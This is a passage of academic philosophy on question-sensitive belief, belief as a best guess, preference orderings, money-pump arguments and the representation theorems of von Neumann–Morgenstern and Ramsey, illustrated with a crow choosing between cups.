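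However, the principle explains Tom's letter better than it explains his failure to answer the sphinx. Given what he believes about spelling, it predicts what he writes in the letter, but it predicts the failure only if we add that he has no answer to the sphinx's question, and the main evidence for that is the failure itself. To avoid circularity, Hoek needs some independent reason to think that ordinary beliefs are directed at questions.

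He finds evidence in the way we report beliefs. When Tom is talking to the sphinx, "Tom knows that *dreamt* ends in -MT", with the stress on "dreamt", sounds false because it suggests that he could pick the word out. "Tom knows that dreamt ends in *-MT*", with the stress on the letters, sounds true. Stress also affects which question a sentence answers, so this difference is some evidence that we already keep track of the question when we say what someone believes.

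A defender of the classical principle could say instead that Tom has an ordinary belief about the spelling and that something prevented him from acting on it. Elga and Rayo hold a similar view, on which separate conditions determine when a belief takes effect. Hoek objects that if beliefs guided action only now and then, we couldn't use them to explain what people do. We explain why Mary eats beans every day by saying she thinks it will keep her healthy. This would be a poor explanation if people usually failed to act on their beliefs.

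### Closure returns

Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue in *Idle Questions* that Hoek's theory has much the same problem as the theory it replaces. In Hoek's theory, people's answers to different questions constrain each other. If you believe an answer to a large question, you believe whatever follows from it about any part of that question. If you have beliefs about both a question and one of its parts, your belief about the larger question includes your belief about the part.

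Kipper and colleagues apply the first of these rules to Chip, who has memorised his bank card's three-digit security code, 107. If a bank teller asks for the code, he answers at once, so he seems to believe that it is 107, as an answer to "What is the code?" But every complete answer to that question determines whether the code is prime, so "Is the code prime?" is part of that question. Since 107 is prime, Hoek's theory implies that Chip believes the code is prime. By the same reasoning, he believes that it is the 28th prime number, along with every other mathematical fact about 107 that he might never have worked out. Hoek could deny that Chip believes the code is 107, but then hardly anyone would believe an answer to a question with many possible answers.

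Joe's eggs are a similar problem for Hoek's theory. If Joe has an answer to the single question "How many cartons are there, and how many eggs are in each?", the theory implies that he believes there are 156 eggs, because the question of how many eggs there are in total is part of that question. The theory can avoid this result only if Joe keeps his answer about the number of cartons separate from his answer about their size.

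The second rule conflicts with one of the examples Hoek used to introduce the theory. Juliet finds a note about a phone call, but the number is smudged and she can read only the last digits, 6300. She recognises the number as Romeo's and goes to see him. When no one answers the door, she goes to a phone booth, dials 212-529 and finds that she can't remember the rest. Hoek's explanation is that recognising the digits and recalling them answer different questions. But "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?" is part of "What is Romeo's number?" In the phone booth, Juliet has a partial answer to the larger question, namely that the number starts with 212-529. So by the second rule, she should combine it with her answer to the smaller question and dial the whole number.

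Kipper and colleagues add that Tom's case has a similar problem. "Does 'dreamt' end in -MT?" is part of the spelling question, so Tom has an answer to it. It is also part of "Which English words end in -MT?", so if Tom has any belief about that question, he should be able to answer the sphinx. He presumably has one, because he knows that "cat" doesn't end in -MT. Hoek has to say that Tom has no view at all on which words end in -MT, which is much harder to accept than that he can't think of such a word.

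Weaker theories have the same problem. In their other paper, Kipper and colleagues show that any theory of this kind, including Yalcin's, implies a simpler rule: if you believe one answer to a question, you believe every answer to the same question that follows from it. "The code is prime" is a partial answer to "What is the code?", so Chip still believes it. And because these theories build questions and answers from sets of worlds, they can't distinguish "The code is a three-digit prime" from "The code is 101, or 103, or 107", and so on through the whole list. Someone could easily believe one without believing the other.

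They also argue that the number of cells is the wrong measure of how hard a question is. Whether a given chess position has a forced checkmate is a yes-or-no question, so it takes 1 bit to answer, while "What is the position?" takes about 133 bits. Yet a player can take in the position at a glance and be unable to tell whether it has a forced checkmate. The checkmate question is difficult because searching through the possible moves takes time.

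The chess case is a problem for Hoek's rules as well as for Yalcin's measure. If the rules of chess are the same in every world, the position determines whether there is a forced checkmate, and the checkmate question is part of the question about the position. A player who knows the position should then know the answer without calculating. Hoek recognises that some questions are too big for us to ask, so he could say that the player has an answer for each square but none for the whole board. That seems forced for a strong player who can set up the whole position again from memory.

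### Sentences, impossible worlds and algorithms

Kipper and colleagues consider several replies Hoek could give. One is that Chip does believe the code is prime but doesn't realise that the English sentence "The code is prime" is true. They find this implausible for someone who understands the sentence. The reply also doesn't fit all of Chip's decisions. If he is deciding whether to change his code to a prime number for security, the payoffs depend on whether the code is prime, not on what an English sentence means.

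Another response is to add impossible worlds, such as worlds in which the code is 107 but is not prime. Chip could then believe that the code is 107 without believing that it is prime. But there would also be impossible worlds in which it is 5 July but not July, so the date would no longer determine the month. No question would be part of any other, and Hoek's rules would never apply. Adding impossible worlds would also solve the original problem without questions, so there would be less need for them.

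Hoek could instead drop the rules and allow any collection of question-answer pairs as a belief state. But he derives the rules from his revised belief-action principle, so he would have to give up the principle too. Kipper and colleagues do find a possible gap in his derivation of the rule about combining answers. The derivation assumes that someone who chooses an option on its own would still choose it as part of a pair of choices. If Hoek rejected that assumption, he might be able to explain Juliet and Tom, but he would still have to say that Chip knows all about the number 107.

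Kipper and colleagues think questions are only one of the circumstances that affect whether someone can use what they know. Chip might recognise his code in a multiple-choice test but fail to produce it when given a blank space. He might forget it when he is stressed or when loud music is playing. They compare a belief to a match's disposition to light when struck, which depends on oxygen. On their account, each belief has its own normal conditions, and the believer has to act on it only when those conditions hold.

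In the more formal version of this account, a person also has an algorithm for making decisions within a limited time. To believe something is to have an algorithm that, in all the normal conditions for that belief, avoids bad options before time runs out. An option is bad if it never does better than some alternative, and sometimes does worse, in the worlds where the belief and the relevant background facts are true. To believe that his code is among 101, 103, 107 and so on, Chip has to be able to answer quickly when someone reads him the list. To believe that it is prime, he has to be able to answer quickly when asked whether it is. His algorithm may let him do the first but not the second, even though both answers are true in the same worlds.

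The account also explains why beliefs tend to come in groups. The usual way to check whether 294 is divisible by 6 includes checking whether it is divisible by 2, so people who believe it is divisible by 6 usually also believe it is divisible by 2. Someone who had memorised a list of multiples of 6 might not have the second belief.

This account handles Chip and the chess player better than Hoek's theory does, but what it rules out is less clear. If we can choose the normal conditions for each belief after seeing what someone does, we can make the account fit almost any behaviour. Kipper and colleagues answer a similar worry by pointing out that fragility and solubility also depend on normal conditions, yet we explain a great deal by saying that vases are fragile and sugar is soluble. That is true, but in those cases we know fairly well what the normal conditions are. Kipper and colleagues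 describe their proposal as tentative and leave open how to extend it to credences.

### Belief as a best guess

So far, questions have affected which of their beliefs a person can use. Some philosophers think that what it is rational to believe can also depend on the question, even when the evidence is the same. *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević, 2025) develops a formal model of this idea, in which a belief is a best guess.

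An urn holds 45 blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow marbles, and someone draws one at random. If you are asked what colour it is, "blue" is a reasonable reply, because blue is the most likely colour. But if the question is whether the marble is blue or not, it is more reasonable to think that it is not, since the probability of that is 0.55. Your credences are the same in both cases. So in this sense of belief, you can believe something to which you give a credence below one half, and believe its negation when you consider another question.

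In Jovićević's model, a number t, which is at least 1, represents how cautious the believer is. If one complete answer to the question is more than t times as probable as each of the others, the person believes it. If none is, we apply the same test to answers that combine two cells, then three, and so on. We compare only answers that don't skip a more probable cell between two of their own, so "blue or red", which leaves out green, doesn't count. If no answer of any size passes, the person believes only the trivial answer.

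With t = 1, you believe that the marble is blue, because 0.45 is greater than 0.30. With t = 1.5, you are more cautious and don't believe this, because 0.45 is not greater than 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.45. You still believe that the marble is blue or green, because that answer has a probability of 0.75, which is greater than 1.5 times the 0.45 of its closest rival, "green or red" (1.5 × 0.45 = 0.675).

Mandelkern describes two lotteries that support the same conclusion. Susie has 450 of the 1,000 tickets in each. In the first, Billie has the other 550, and if someone asks who you think will win, it seems right to say Billie. In the second, 550 different people have one ticket each, and it seems right to answer the same question with Susie. But if the question is whether you think Susie will win, "no" seems right in both lotteries. Mandelkern notes that these judgements might just reflect a mistake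 about probability. This is hard to rule out, since "Who do you think will win?" might be a request for the best bet rather than for an opinion.

If we take the judgements seriously, they suggest an answer to the lottery problem, which a credence threshold couldn't solve. You believe that each ticket will lose when the question is whether that ticket will win, and you believe that one ticket will win when the question is whether any will. You don't have to combine these beliefs, because they are answers to different questions.

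There are several competing models of guessing. Ben Holguín allows any answer that doesn't leave out a cell more probable than one it includes. This permits both "blue" and "blue or green", and the believer may choose either. Kevin Dorst and Mandelkern treat a guess as a compromise between being right and being informative. They score an answer by multiplying its probability by J^r, where r is the proportion of the question's cells it rules out and J ≥ 1 measures how much the guesser values information. For the urn with J = 4, "blue or green" scores 0.75 × 4^0.5 = 1.5, "blue" scores about 1.27, and the trivial answer scores 1. "Blue" is the best guess only when J is above about 7.7.

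Jovićević argues that his model handles equally likely answers better than Dorst and Mandelkern's. If green and red each have a probability of 0.25 and blue has 0.42, it would be arbitrary to guess "blue or green" and leave out red. Their model sometimes recommends such a guess, but his never does.

His model does badly in a different case, which has the same structure as Kelly and Lin's doctor example. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the question is on which flip this happened. The probability is 1/2 for the first flip, 1/4 for the second, and so on. If t is below 2, you believe that it was the first flip. If t is 2 or more, you believe only the trivial answer. So you can't believe that the coin landed heads within the first ten flips without also believing that it did so on the first, although the probability that it took ten flips or fewer is over 99.9 per cent. Jovićević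 replies that you can believe it took ten flips or fewer as an answer to the yes-or-no question whether it did. He also thinks that "within ten flips" would be a misleading answer to the original question, because it suggests that the number ten is special. This explains why the answer might be odd to say, but not why it would be irrational to believe.

Whatever the best model of guessing is, beliefs of this kind can't guide action in the way Hoek describes. Suppose the crow's credences are 0.4 in w₁, 0.05 in w₂, 0.3 in w₃ and 0.25 in w₄. With t = 1, its best guess about the four-cell question is w₁, where the food is on the left. Its best guess about the food question is that the food is on the right, since that has probability 0.55. The choice between the cups raises both questions, and the crow would lift the left cup if it acted on its first guess and the right cup if it acted on its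 second. Its credences do determine which cup it should lift, since the expected utility is 4.5 for the left cup and 5.5 for the right. Jovićević doesn't claim that belief in his sense is the same as full belief, and leaves open how the two are related.

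## Preference as an ordering of alternatives

The third part of the triple (L, Q, ≽) is the preference order. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B from the crow's point of view.

We can define two more relations from this one. The crow *strictly prefers* A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. It is *indifferent* between them, written A ∼ B, if A ≽ B and B ≽ A. So the crow can't strictly prefer A to B and also B to A, and it can't be indifferent between them while strictly preferring one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, philosophers usually take these facts to be part of what "preference" means.

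Two further conditions are more controversial. An order is *complete* if, for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. It is *transitive* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. A weaker condition, *acyclicity*, only rules out cycles of strict preference, such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. The crow's ranking of food above insects above nothing is complete and transitive. If its order were incomplete, the crow would not rank some pairs at all, which is different from being indifferent between them.

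### Ranking worlds and ranking propositions

It matters whether the order ranks worlds or propositions. When the worlds also specify the crow's act, all twelve fall into three tiers: food, insects and nothing.

This ranking does not determine whether the crow prefers lifting the left cup to leaving. The proposition that it lifts the left cup contains two worlds from the top tier and two from the bottom, while the proposition that it leaves contains the four in the middle. With the original utilities of 10, 3 and 0, and a credence of c that the food is on the left, lifting left has an expected utility of 10c and leaving has an expected utility of 3. Lifting left is better only if c is above 0.3. A crow with credence 0.6 therefore prefers lifting left, and one with credence 0.2 prefers leaving, though both rank all twelve worlds the same way.

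Richard Jeffrey's decision theory ranks propositions by combining values with credences. As van Rooy, in *Some analyses of pro-attitudes*, presents it, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities:

d(A) = Σ P(w) × d(w) / P(A), where the sum is over the worlds w in A.

Suppose the crow has credence 0.5 that it will lift the left cup, split into 0.3 for worlds where it finds food and 0.2 for worlds where it finds nothing. The desirability of lifting left is then (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.5 = 6. This equals the expected utility from the original example because lifting the cup gives the crow no evidence about where the food is.

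We can therefore distinguish *basic* preferences from *derived* ones. Basic preferences are between what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls final outcomes, which specify everything the creature cares about. If the crow does not care about the lid, it has only three final outcomes to rank. Derived preferences are between acts or propositions that leave open something the creature cares about, so they also depend on its credences. If the crow sees the keeper move the food to the right, it will stop preferring the left cup to the insects, although its basic preferences have not changed.

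A basic preference can still have reasons behind it. Van Benthem and Liu (2010), in *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences*, describe how to order worlds using a ranked list of criteria. Of two worlds, the better one meets the first criterion on which they differ. If the crow's first criterion is getting food and its second is getting insects, this gives the three tiers. They also report a theorem that any reflexive and transitive order of worlds can arise from some set of criteria, if we allow some criteria to have no fixed priority over others. So we can't tell from the order alone whether the crow has reasons for its preferences or what they are.

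### Ranking propositions without credences

Logicians have proposed several rules for extending an order of worlds to sets of worlds without using credences. Van Benthem and Liu discuss two of them:

- A is at least as good as B if every world in A is at least as good as every world in B. This rule comes from Georg Henrik von Wright, a pioneer of the logic of preference.
- A is at least as good as B if, for every world in B, some world in A is at least as good.

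The two rules give different results for the crow when all four arrangements of food and lid are live. On von Wright's rule, lifting left and leaving are unranked, because lifting left sometimes yields food and sometimes nothing. On the other rule, lifting left is strictly better than leaving, because for every world where the crow gets insects, there is a world where it lifts the left cup and gets food, and it never does as well by leaving.

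Here, the second rule amounts to comparing the best possible outcomes. A crow following this rule would prefer the left cup to the insects even if its credence in "left" were 0.01. Van Benthem and Liu also mention comparing the worst outcomes, which would make the crow prefer leaving even if its credence in "left" were 0.99. If the crow watches the keeper put the food on the left and we consider only live worlds, all three rules favour lifting the left cup. The rules work well when the live possibilities settle each act's outcome, but they are not enough for a creature that is unsure.

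In another approach, which the linguist Irene Heim proposed in 1992, someone prefers A to B if, for every world compatible with their beliefs, the most similar A-world is better than the most similar B-world. Van Rooy tests this rule on a German general who can attack France through Belgium or directly across the border. The French may expect only a direct attack, or they may have prepared for both. The ranking of the outcomes below is van Rooy's, and the numbers are one example that fits it.

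| Attack | French expect only a direct attack | French have prepared for both |
|---|---|---|
| Through Belgium | 10 (easy victory) | 4 |
| Direct | 0 (defeat) | 5 (simpler transport) |

Heim's rule compares the outcomes within each column. The direct attack is slightly better in the second column, so by this rule the general does not prefer to go through Belgium. But if the two columns are equally likely, the Belgian route has an average value of 7 and the direct attack 2.5. The direct attack has the higher expected utility only if the probability that the French have prepared for both is above 10/11. Van Rooy concludes that Jeffrey's theory does better here, though he is not sure that it is better in general.

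Osherson and Weinstein (2011), in *Preference based on reasons*, rank propositions by comparing one representative world from each. Someone deciding whether to install a fire alarm compares her home with an alarm, and otherwise much as it is now, to her home without one. This plausibly describes how people often deliberate. But if the crow imagined only one outcome of lifting the left cup, its preference would depend on whether it happened to imagine finding food. Osherson and Weinstein avoid this by assuming that the utilities already take probabilities into account, so their theory relies on credences as well.

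More generally, any rule that uses only the order of worlds must give the same answer for a crow with credence 0.6 and a crow with credence 0.2, so it can't always match expected utility.

### Starr's preference relations

Starr starts with preferences between propositions instead of deriving them. His *preference relation* is a set of ordered pairs of propositions, with the first in each pair strictly preferred to the second. The propositions contain only live worlds. An alternative is a *good choice* if it is better than at least one other alternative and not worse than any.

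The full definition also requires that a pair of propositions can guide a choice only if the two together contain every live world. This allows for conditional preferences. For example, a crow might prefer lifting the left cup when the lid is red to not lifting it when the lid is red. Neither proposition contains the worlds with a blue lid, so the preference cannot guide the crow's choice until the crow learns that the lid is red.

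If the crow prefers a to b and also prefers b to a, neither is a good choice. Preferences for the impossible are defective too. Starr imagines someone who says that unicorns have never existed and never will, and then asks for one. This person ranks the empty proposition, which nobody can make true, above a live one.

A preference relation can leave at least one good choice and still be irrational, as an example from Starr shows. Adapting it to the crow, suppose the crow can open a box of nuts, lift the left cup, do both or do neither. Let c be the proposition that it opens the box, d that it does not, a that it lifts the left cup and b that it does not. The crow's preferences are {⟨c, d⟩, ⟨a, b⟩, ⟨b, a⟩}. Opening the box is the only good choice, because it is better than not opening it and the crow ranks nothing above it. The preferences are still irrational, because the crow prefers lifting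 the cup to not lifting it and also prefers not lifting it to lifting it.

Then the keeper locks the box. The crow rules out c, so its only remaining preferences are for a over b and for b over a. It must either lift the left cup or not, and it ranks each of these below the other. The cycle was there from the start, but it didn't affect whether the crow had a good choice while the box was open.

Starr catches cycles of this kind by testing every part of a preference relation as well as the whole. The relation is rational only if every non-empty set of its pairs yields at least one good choice, none of the good choices is impossible, and the agent could carry out all of them together. The pairs ⟨a, b⟩ and ⟨b, a⟩ fail this test by themselves, so the crow's preferences were already irrational before the keeper locked the box. Starr counts them as irrational even if the box is never locked, because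 the crow had foreseen that it might have to do without the nuts, and its preferences would then have left it with nothing to choose.

Because the good choices must be compatible, a single relation can't represent a crow that would be happy to lift either cup but can lift only one. Starr represents such cases with a *preference state*, a set of competing preference relations, each of which can guide what the agent does. A child whose parent says "Take out the trash or wash the dishes!" has a preference state with two relations, one for each chore, and can act on either. The state is rational if each relation in it is rational.

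Starr also has a technical reason to rank propositions instead of worlds. Doing so lets him distinguish indifference from cyclic preferences. A crow that is indifferent to the lid's colour prefers both "red" and "blue" to the empty proposition, but prefers neither colour to the other. A crow with cyclic preferences prefers red to blue and blue to red.

This model suits imperatives, because a command can directly introduce a preference for lifting the left cup. Without a command, the crow's preference for lifting the left cup comes from its preference for food and its credence about where the food is. Starr's relations contain no credences, so they can represent this preference but can't explain why the crow has it.

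### Cyclic preferences and money pumps

People can have cyclic preferences without being obviously confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between three boxes, each of which contains a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because she finds its red ornament more attractive and the other colours equally attractive. She prefers box 2 to box 3 only because of its green ornament, and box 3 to box 1 only because of its blue one.

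The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean has three contracts for a new member of staff. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The new member of staff prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious job pays only a little less. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

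She starts with A. The dean offers to exchange it for C if she pays him $20, and she accepts. She then pays $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has the contract she started with and has lost $60, and the dean can begin again. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that arguments of this kind need two assumptions. She must be able to combine the contracts with money, and there must always be some amount she would pay for the next exchange, however much she has already paid.

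A common reply is that she could see what was coming and refuse. If she knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers, she can work backwards from the last one. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers A to B by more than $20. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and a total loss of $60, while refusing it would leave her with C and a loss of $20. She prefers the latter, so she would refuse the second offer. She therefore accepts only the first offer, paying $20 for a contract she prefers to the one she had.

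This reply works against the standard pump, but the dean can instead ask for the money at the start, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Upfront Money Pump. With the same contracts, it works as follows.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She has A, having paid $20 | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | She has B, at no cost | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | She has C, at no cost | She has A, at no cost |

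She knows all this in advance. At the third offer, she would choose C over A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and having A but $20 less, so she pays the $20. Yet if she had refused all three offers, she would have kept A without paying anything.

Earlier money pumps against people who reason backwards relied on the assumption that someone would go on choosing rationally, and trusting herself to do so, even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reject this assumption as implausible in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The upfront version does not need it, because each choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the series of offers.

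A stronger objection concerns what her preferences are about. She might prefer A with a loss of $20 to B in general, but prefer B to paying $20 for A when she could have kept A for nothing. If these two ways of having A and $20 less are different outcomes, she can refuse the first offer. A contribution to the LessWrong forum discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* makes a similar point about an agent who is content to cycle through A, B and C forever, even if it pays each time. The agent may like that history of the world, and its preferences between whole histories need not contain a cycle.

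*Money-Pump Arguments* replies that we should treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. Otherwise, we could excuse any sequence of choices by describing the outcomes in enough detail. It also claims that rationality requires her to be indifferent to whether she could have kept A for nothing. This restriction on what she may care about is reasonable, but the money pump alone doesn't establish it. The argument is convincing against cycles in basic preferences only once we have decided which differences between outcomes count.

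Even if cyclic preferences are irrational, a crow could have them. Donald Davidson gave a different argument for transitivity, which also applies to describing preferences. He argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be hard to see what measuring length with numbers could mean, and that we should likewise interpret "preferred to" as transitive. This is a good reason to look for a transitive description of the crow's preferences before concluding that they are cyclic. But a record of its choices between pairs of foods would still be informative if no such description fitted.

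### Incomplete preferences

Completeness is less plausible than transitivity, and we often manage without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone choosing one of five objects only needs to know which she likes best, not how she ranks the other four. She would discover some of the missing preferences if she thought about them, but for others, nothing yet determines which ranking she would settle on. Reflection may never resolve some comparisons, such as whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

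The small-improvement argument is meant to answer a defender of completeness who says that we are indifferent in these cases. Suppose the crow has to choose between food and a safe place to roost, and doesn't prefer either. The keeper then adds a nut to the food. The crow prefers the food with the nut to the food without it, so if it had been indifferent between the food and the roost, it should now prefer the improved food to the roost. But it may still have no preference between the two. In that case, it wasn't indifferent before the nut was added, and its preferences are incomplete.

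This argument assumes that if A ≻ B and B ∼ C, then A ≻ C. This follows from transitivity, but someone who can't notice small differences may violate it. Suppose you like your coffee without sugar and can taste a difference of two grains but not of one. You prefer no grains to two, but you are indifferent between two grains and one, and between one and none. This is the same pattern as the crow's, but your preferences are complete. Limited discrimination doesn't seem to explain the crow's case, though, because the crow can easily tell food from a roost and its difficulty is in weighing them against each other.

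We can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. Then A ≽ B if every function in the set gives A at least as high a number as B. For example, one function might give more weight to food and another more weight to safety.

| Alternative | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 12 | 0 |
| Food with an extra nut | 13 | 1 |
| Safe roost | 0 | 12 |
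| A little food near a fairly safe roost | 5 | 5 |

Both functions rank the food with the extra nut above the food alone, so the crow prefers the food with the nut. They rank the food and the safe roost differently, even after the keeper adds the nut, so the crow has no preference between food and roost in either case. The resulting order is transitive but incomplete. This resembles Starr's preference states, where an agent is undecided between several sets of preferences, but here the crow has a preference only when all the functions agree.

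Under uncertainty, the crow can prefer a gamble to another alternative even though it knows that it prefers neither possible outcome to that alternative. Suppose a coin toss will give the crow either the food or the safe roost. The expected utility of the toss is 6 on both functions, so the crow prefers it to the mixed alternative in the last row, which is worth 5 on both. But the crow doesn't prefer either the food or the safe roost to the mixed alternative.

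Harvey Lederman's *axiom of parity* excludes preferences like this. Under the axiom, a creature that can't rank an outcome against any of a lottery's possible results shouldn't prefer either the lottery or the outcome to the other. Lederman calls the axiom plausible in his abstract (*Proceedings of the Nineteenth conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*, ed. Verbrugge, 2023). But he proves that, when incomplete preferences depend on several separate dimensions of value, the axiom is incompatible with every natural way of extending them from outcomes to lotteries. It even conflicts with the principle that a creature should be indifferent between a lottery and its expected value if the possible results differ along only one dimension. So the crow can have incomplete preferences between outcomes, but it is hard to say what it should prefer when it is unsure which outcome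 an act will lead to.

Incomplete preferences may also be exploitable. A crow that has the food with the extra nut could exchange it for the safe roost, and then exchange the roost for the food without the nut. It would have no preference against either exchange, but would end up with something worse than it started with. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims there is a compelling money-pump argument for completeness. This simple version is weaker than the pump against cycles, because the crow has no preference in favour of either exchange and can refuse both.

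### What a ranking leaves out

Even a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes leaves out how much better one is than another, which is why raising the value of the insects from 3 to 7 could change the crow's decision without changing its ranking. The economist Vilfredo Pareto thought that social scientists should make do with rankings, because they had no accurate way to measure pleasure. A ranking is enough to predict what the crow will do if it knows what each act leads to. If it is unsure, the size of the differences in value also matters. When the insects are worth 3, the crow prefers the left cup to leaving if its credence in "left" is above 0.3. When they are worth 7, its credence must be above 0.7. Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure these differences from preferences between gambles, without measuring pleasure.

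## How a preference order yields probabilities and utilities

We can learn much more about what a creature values and expects if it ranks gambles as well as outcomes. A *representation theorem* states that if a preference order meets certain axioms, there are utilities, and in most versions of the theorem probabilities too, for which the creature prefers one alternative to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A uniqueness result specifies which other utilities and probabilities would fit the same order.

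The theorems differ mainly in what the creature has to rank. *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) distinguishes the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns risk, where the creature knows the chances, from those of Ramsey and the American statistician Leonard Savage, which concern uncertainty. Under uncertainty the creature doesn't know the chances, so the theorem has to derive the creature's probabilities from its preferences. A fourth theorem, by Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, derives them from a ranking of propositions.

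### Utilities from known chances

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's alternatives are *lotteries*. A lottery gives each of finitely many outcomes a chance, and the chances add up to 1. We can write pL + (1 − p)M for the lottery that leads to L with chance p and otherwise to M. The theory treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall chances. In a common modern form, the axioms are:

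- **Order.** The preference order is complete and transitive.
- **Independence.** L ≻ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above 0 and up to 1.
- **Continuity.** If L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a p strictly between 0 and 1 for which M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N.

Columbia University's *Expected-Utility Axioms* states independence as a substitution rule, under which replacing a prize in a lottery with one at least as good never makes the lottery worse.

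Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of them outweighs everything else. If the crow prefers food to insects and insects to death, there must be some small risk of death that it would accept to get food instead of insects. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, thinks people meet this condition. He observes that nobody who would cross the street to greet a friend treats death as infinitely bad, though we often say it is. He mentions that Pascal disagreed, holding that salvation is infinitely good.

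The proof has three steps, which we can follow with the crow. Food is its best outcome and nothing is its worst.

First, a greater chance of food is always better. Suppose one lottery gives the crow a 0.6 chance of food and another gives it a 0.4 chance, and both otherwise give nothing. Both lotteries give food with chance 0.4 and nothing with chance 0.4. In the remaining 0.2, the first gives food and the second gives nothing, so by independence the crow prefers the first.

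Second, the crow values each outcome the same as some chance of food. By continuity, it is indifferent between insects for sure and food with some probability p, and by the first step there is only one such p. Suppose p is 0.3. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and food has a utility of 10, insects must have a utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, which is the number the example has used from the start. If p were 0.7 instead, insects would have a utility of 7.

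Third, we can reduce every lottery to a chance of food. For example, one lottery gives food with chance 0.5, insects with chance 0.4 and nothing with chance 0.1. By independence, we can replace the insects with a 0.3 chance of food without making the lottery better or worse. The total chance of food is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the expected utility is 6.2. The crow should therefore prefer this lottery to a 0.6 chance of food. The same reduction works for any lottery, so the crow always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

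The proof also shows why only the zero and the unit of the scale can be chosen freely. Suppose someone else assigns the crow utilities v whose expected values fit the same preferences. Because the crow is indifferent between insects and a 0.3 chance of food, v(insects) must equal 0.3 × v(food) + 0.7 × v(nothing). If v(food) = 100 and v(nothing) = 20, then v(insects) must be 44. On either scale, the gap between food and insects is 7/3 times the gap between insects and nothing. Squaring the original utilities would give 100, 9 and 0, which preserves the ranking of outcomes but not the ranking of lotteries. A 0.3 chance of food would then have an expected utility of 30 and insects a utility of 9, although the crow is indifferent between them.

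Scales of this kind are called interval scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives calendars as another example, since the Buddhist and Christian calendars number the years from different starting points. The value of food is more than three times that of insects on one scale (10 to 3) but only a little more than twice on the other (100 to 44), so it makes no sense to say that food is "more than three times as good" as insects.

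This calibration depends on finding a point of indifference, which a single choice can't reveal. A crow that takes the insects might prefer them or might be indifferent. Savage suggests adding a tiny bonus to one alternative and then to the other. If the creature always takes whichever has the bonus, it was indifferent before. He admits that the test is partly circular, because the tester has to know already what counts as a bonus.

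### Ramsey's bets

Nobody has told the crow the chance that the food is on the left, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can't measure its credence. Ramsey's earlier essay "Truth and Probability" showed how to measure credence and utility together. This is difficult because a bet's attractiveness depends on both. If the crow likes a bet that gives it a nut when the food is on the left, it may be confident that the food is there, or it may just be very fond of nuts.

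*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes how Ramsey separated credence from value. He started with *conditional prospects*, such as "a nut if the lid is red, and nothing if it is blue". He then looked for a proposition that the agent considers as likely to be true as false, and that is *ethically neutral*, meaning that the agent does not care whether it is true. He used this proposition to measure the agent's values, and then used those values to measure the agent's credence in other propositions.

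Suppose the crow doesn't care about the colour of the lid. The keeper offers it a choice between two prospects with the same prizes in opposite places.

| Prospect | Lid is red | Lid is blue |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nut | Nothing |
| Second | Nothing | Nut |

If the crow is indifferent between the two prospects, its credence that the lid is red must be 0.5. Let P be that credence, and let the nut be worth 10 and nothing be worth 0. The first prospect is then worth 10P and the second 10(1 − P), which are equal only when P = 0.5. The result is the same whatever the nut is worth, as long as its value differs from that of nothing.

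The keeper can now use the lid in place of a fair coin. An outcome that the crow values as much as "a nut if red, nothing if blue" lies halfway between a nut and nothing, at 5. An outcome halfway between that one and nothing lies at 2.5. The keeper could keep halving the intervals, placing the insects between 2.5 and 3.75, then between 2.5 and 3.125, and so on until he has narrowed their value as closely around 3 as he likes. This requires outcomes at all the intermediate values, which could be nuts of different sizes.

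Finally, the keeper finds an outcome that the crow values exactly as much as "a nut if the food is on the left, nothing if it is on the right". Suppose this is a smaller nut worth 6. If P is the crow's credence in "left", then 6 = 10P, so P = 0.6. In general, if a creature is indifferent between A for sure and "B if p, C otherwise", and B and C differ in value, then its credence in p is

P(p) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

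The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition assumes that credences in p and not-p add up to 1. If a crow could have credences in "left" and "right" that added up to 0.9, Ramsey's method couldn't detect this. It would still return a number calculated as if they added up to 1.

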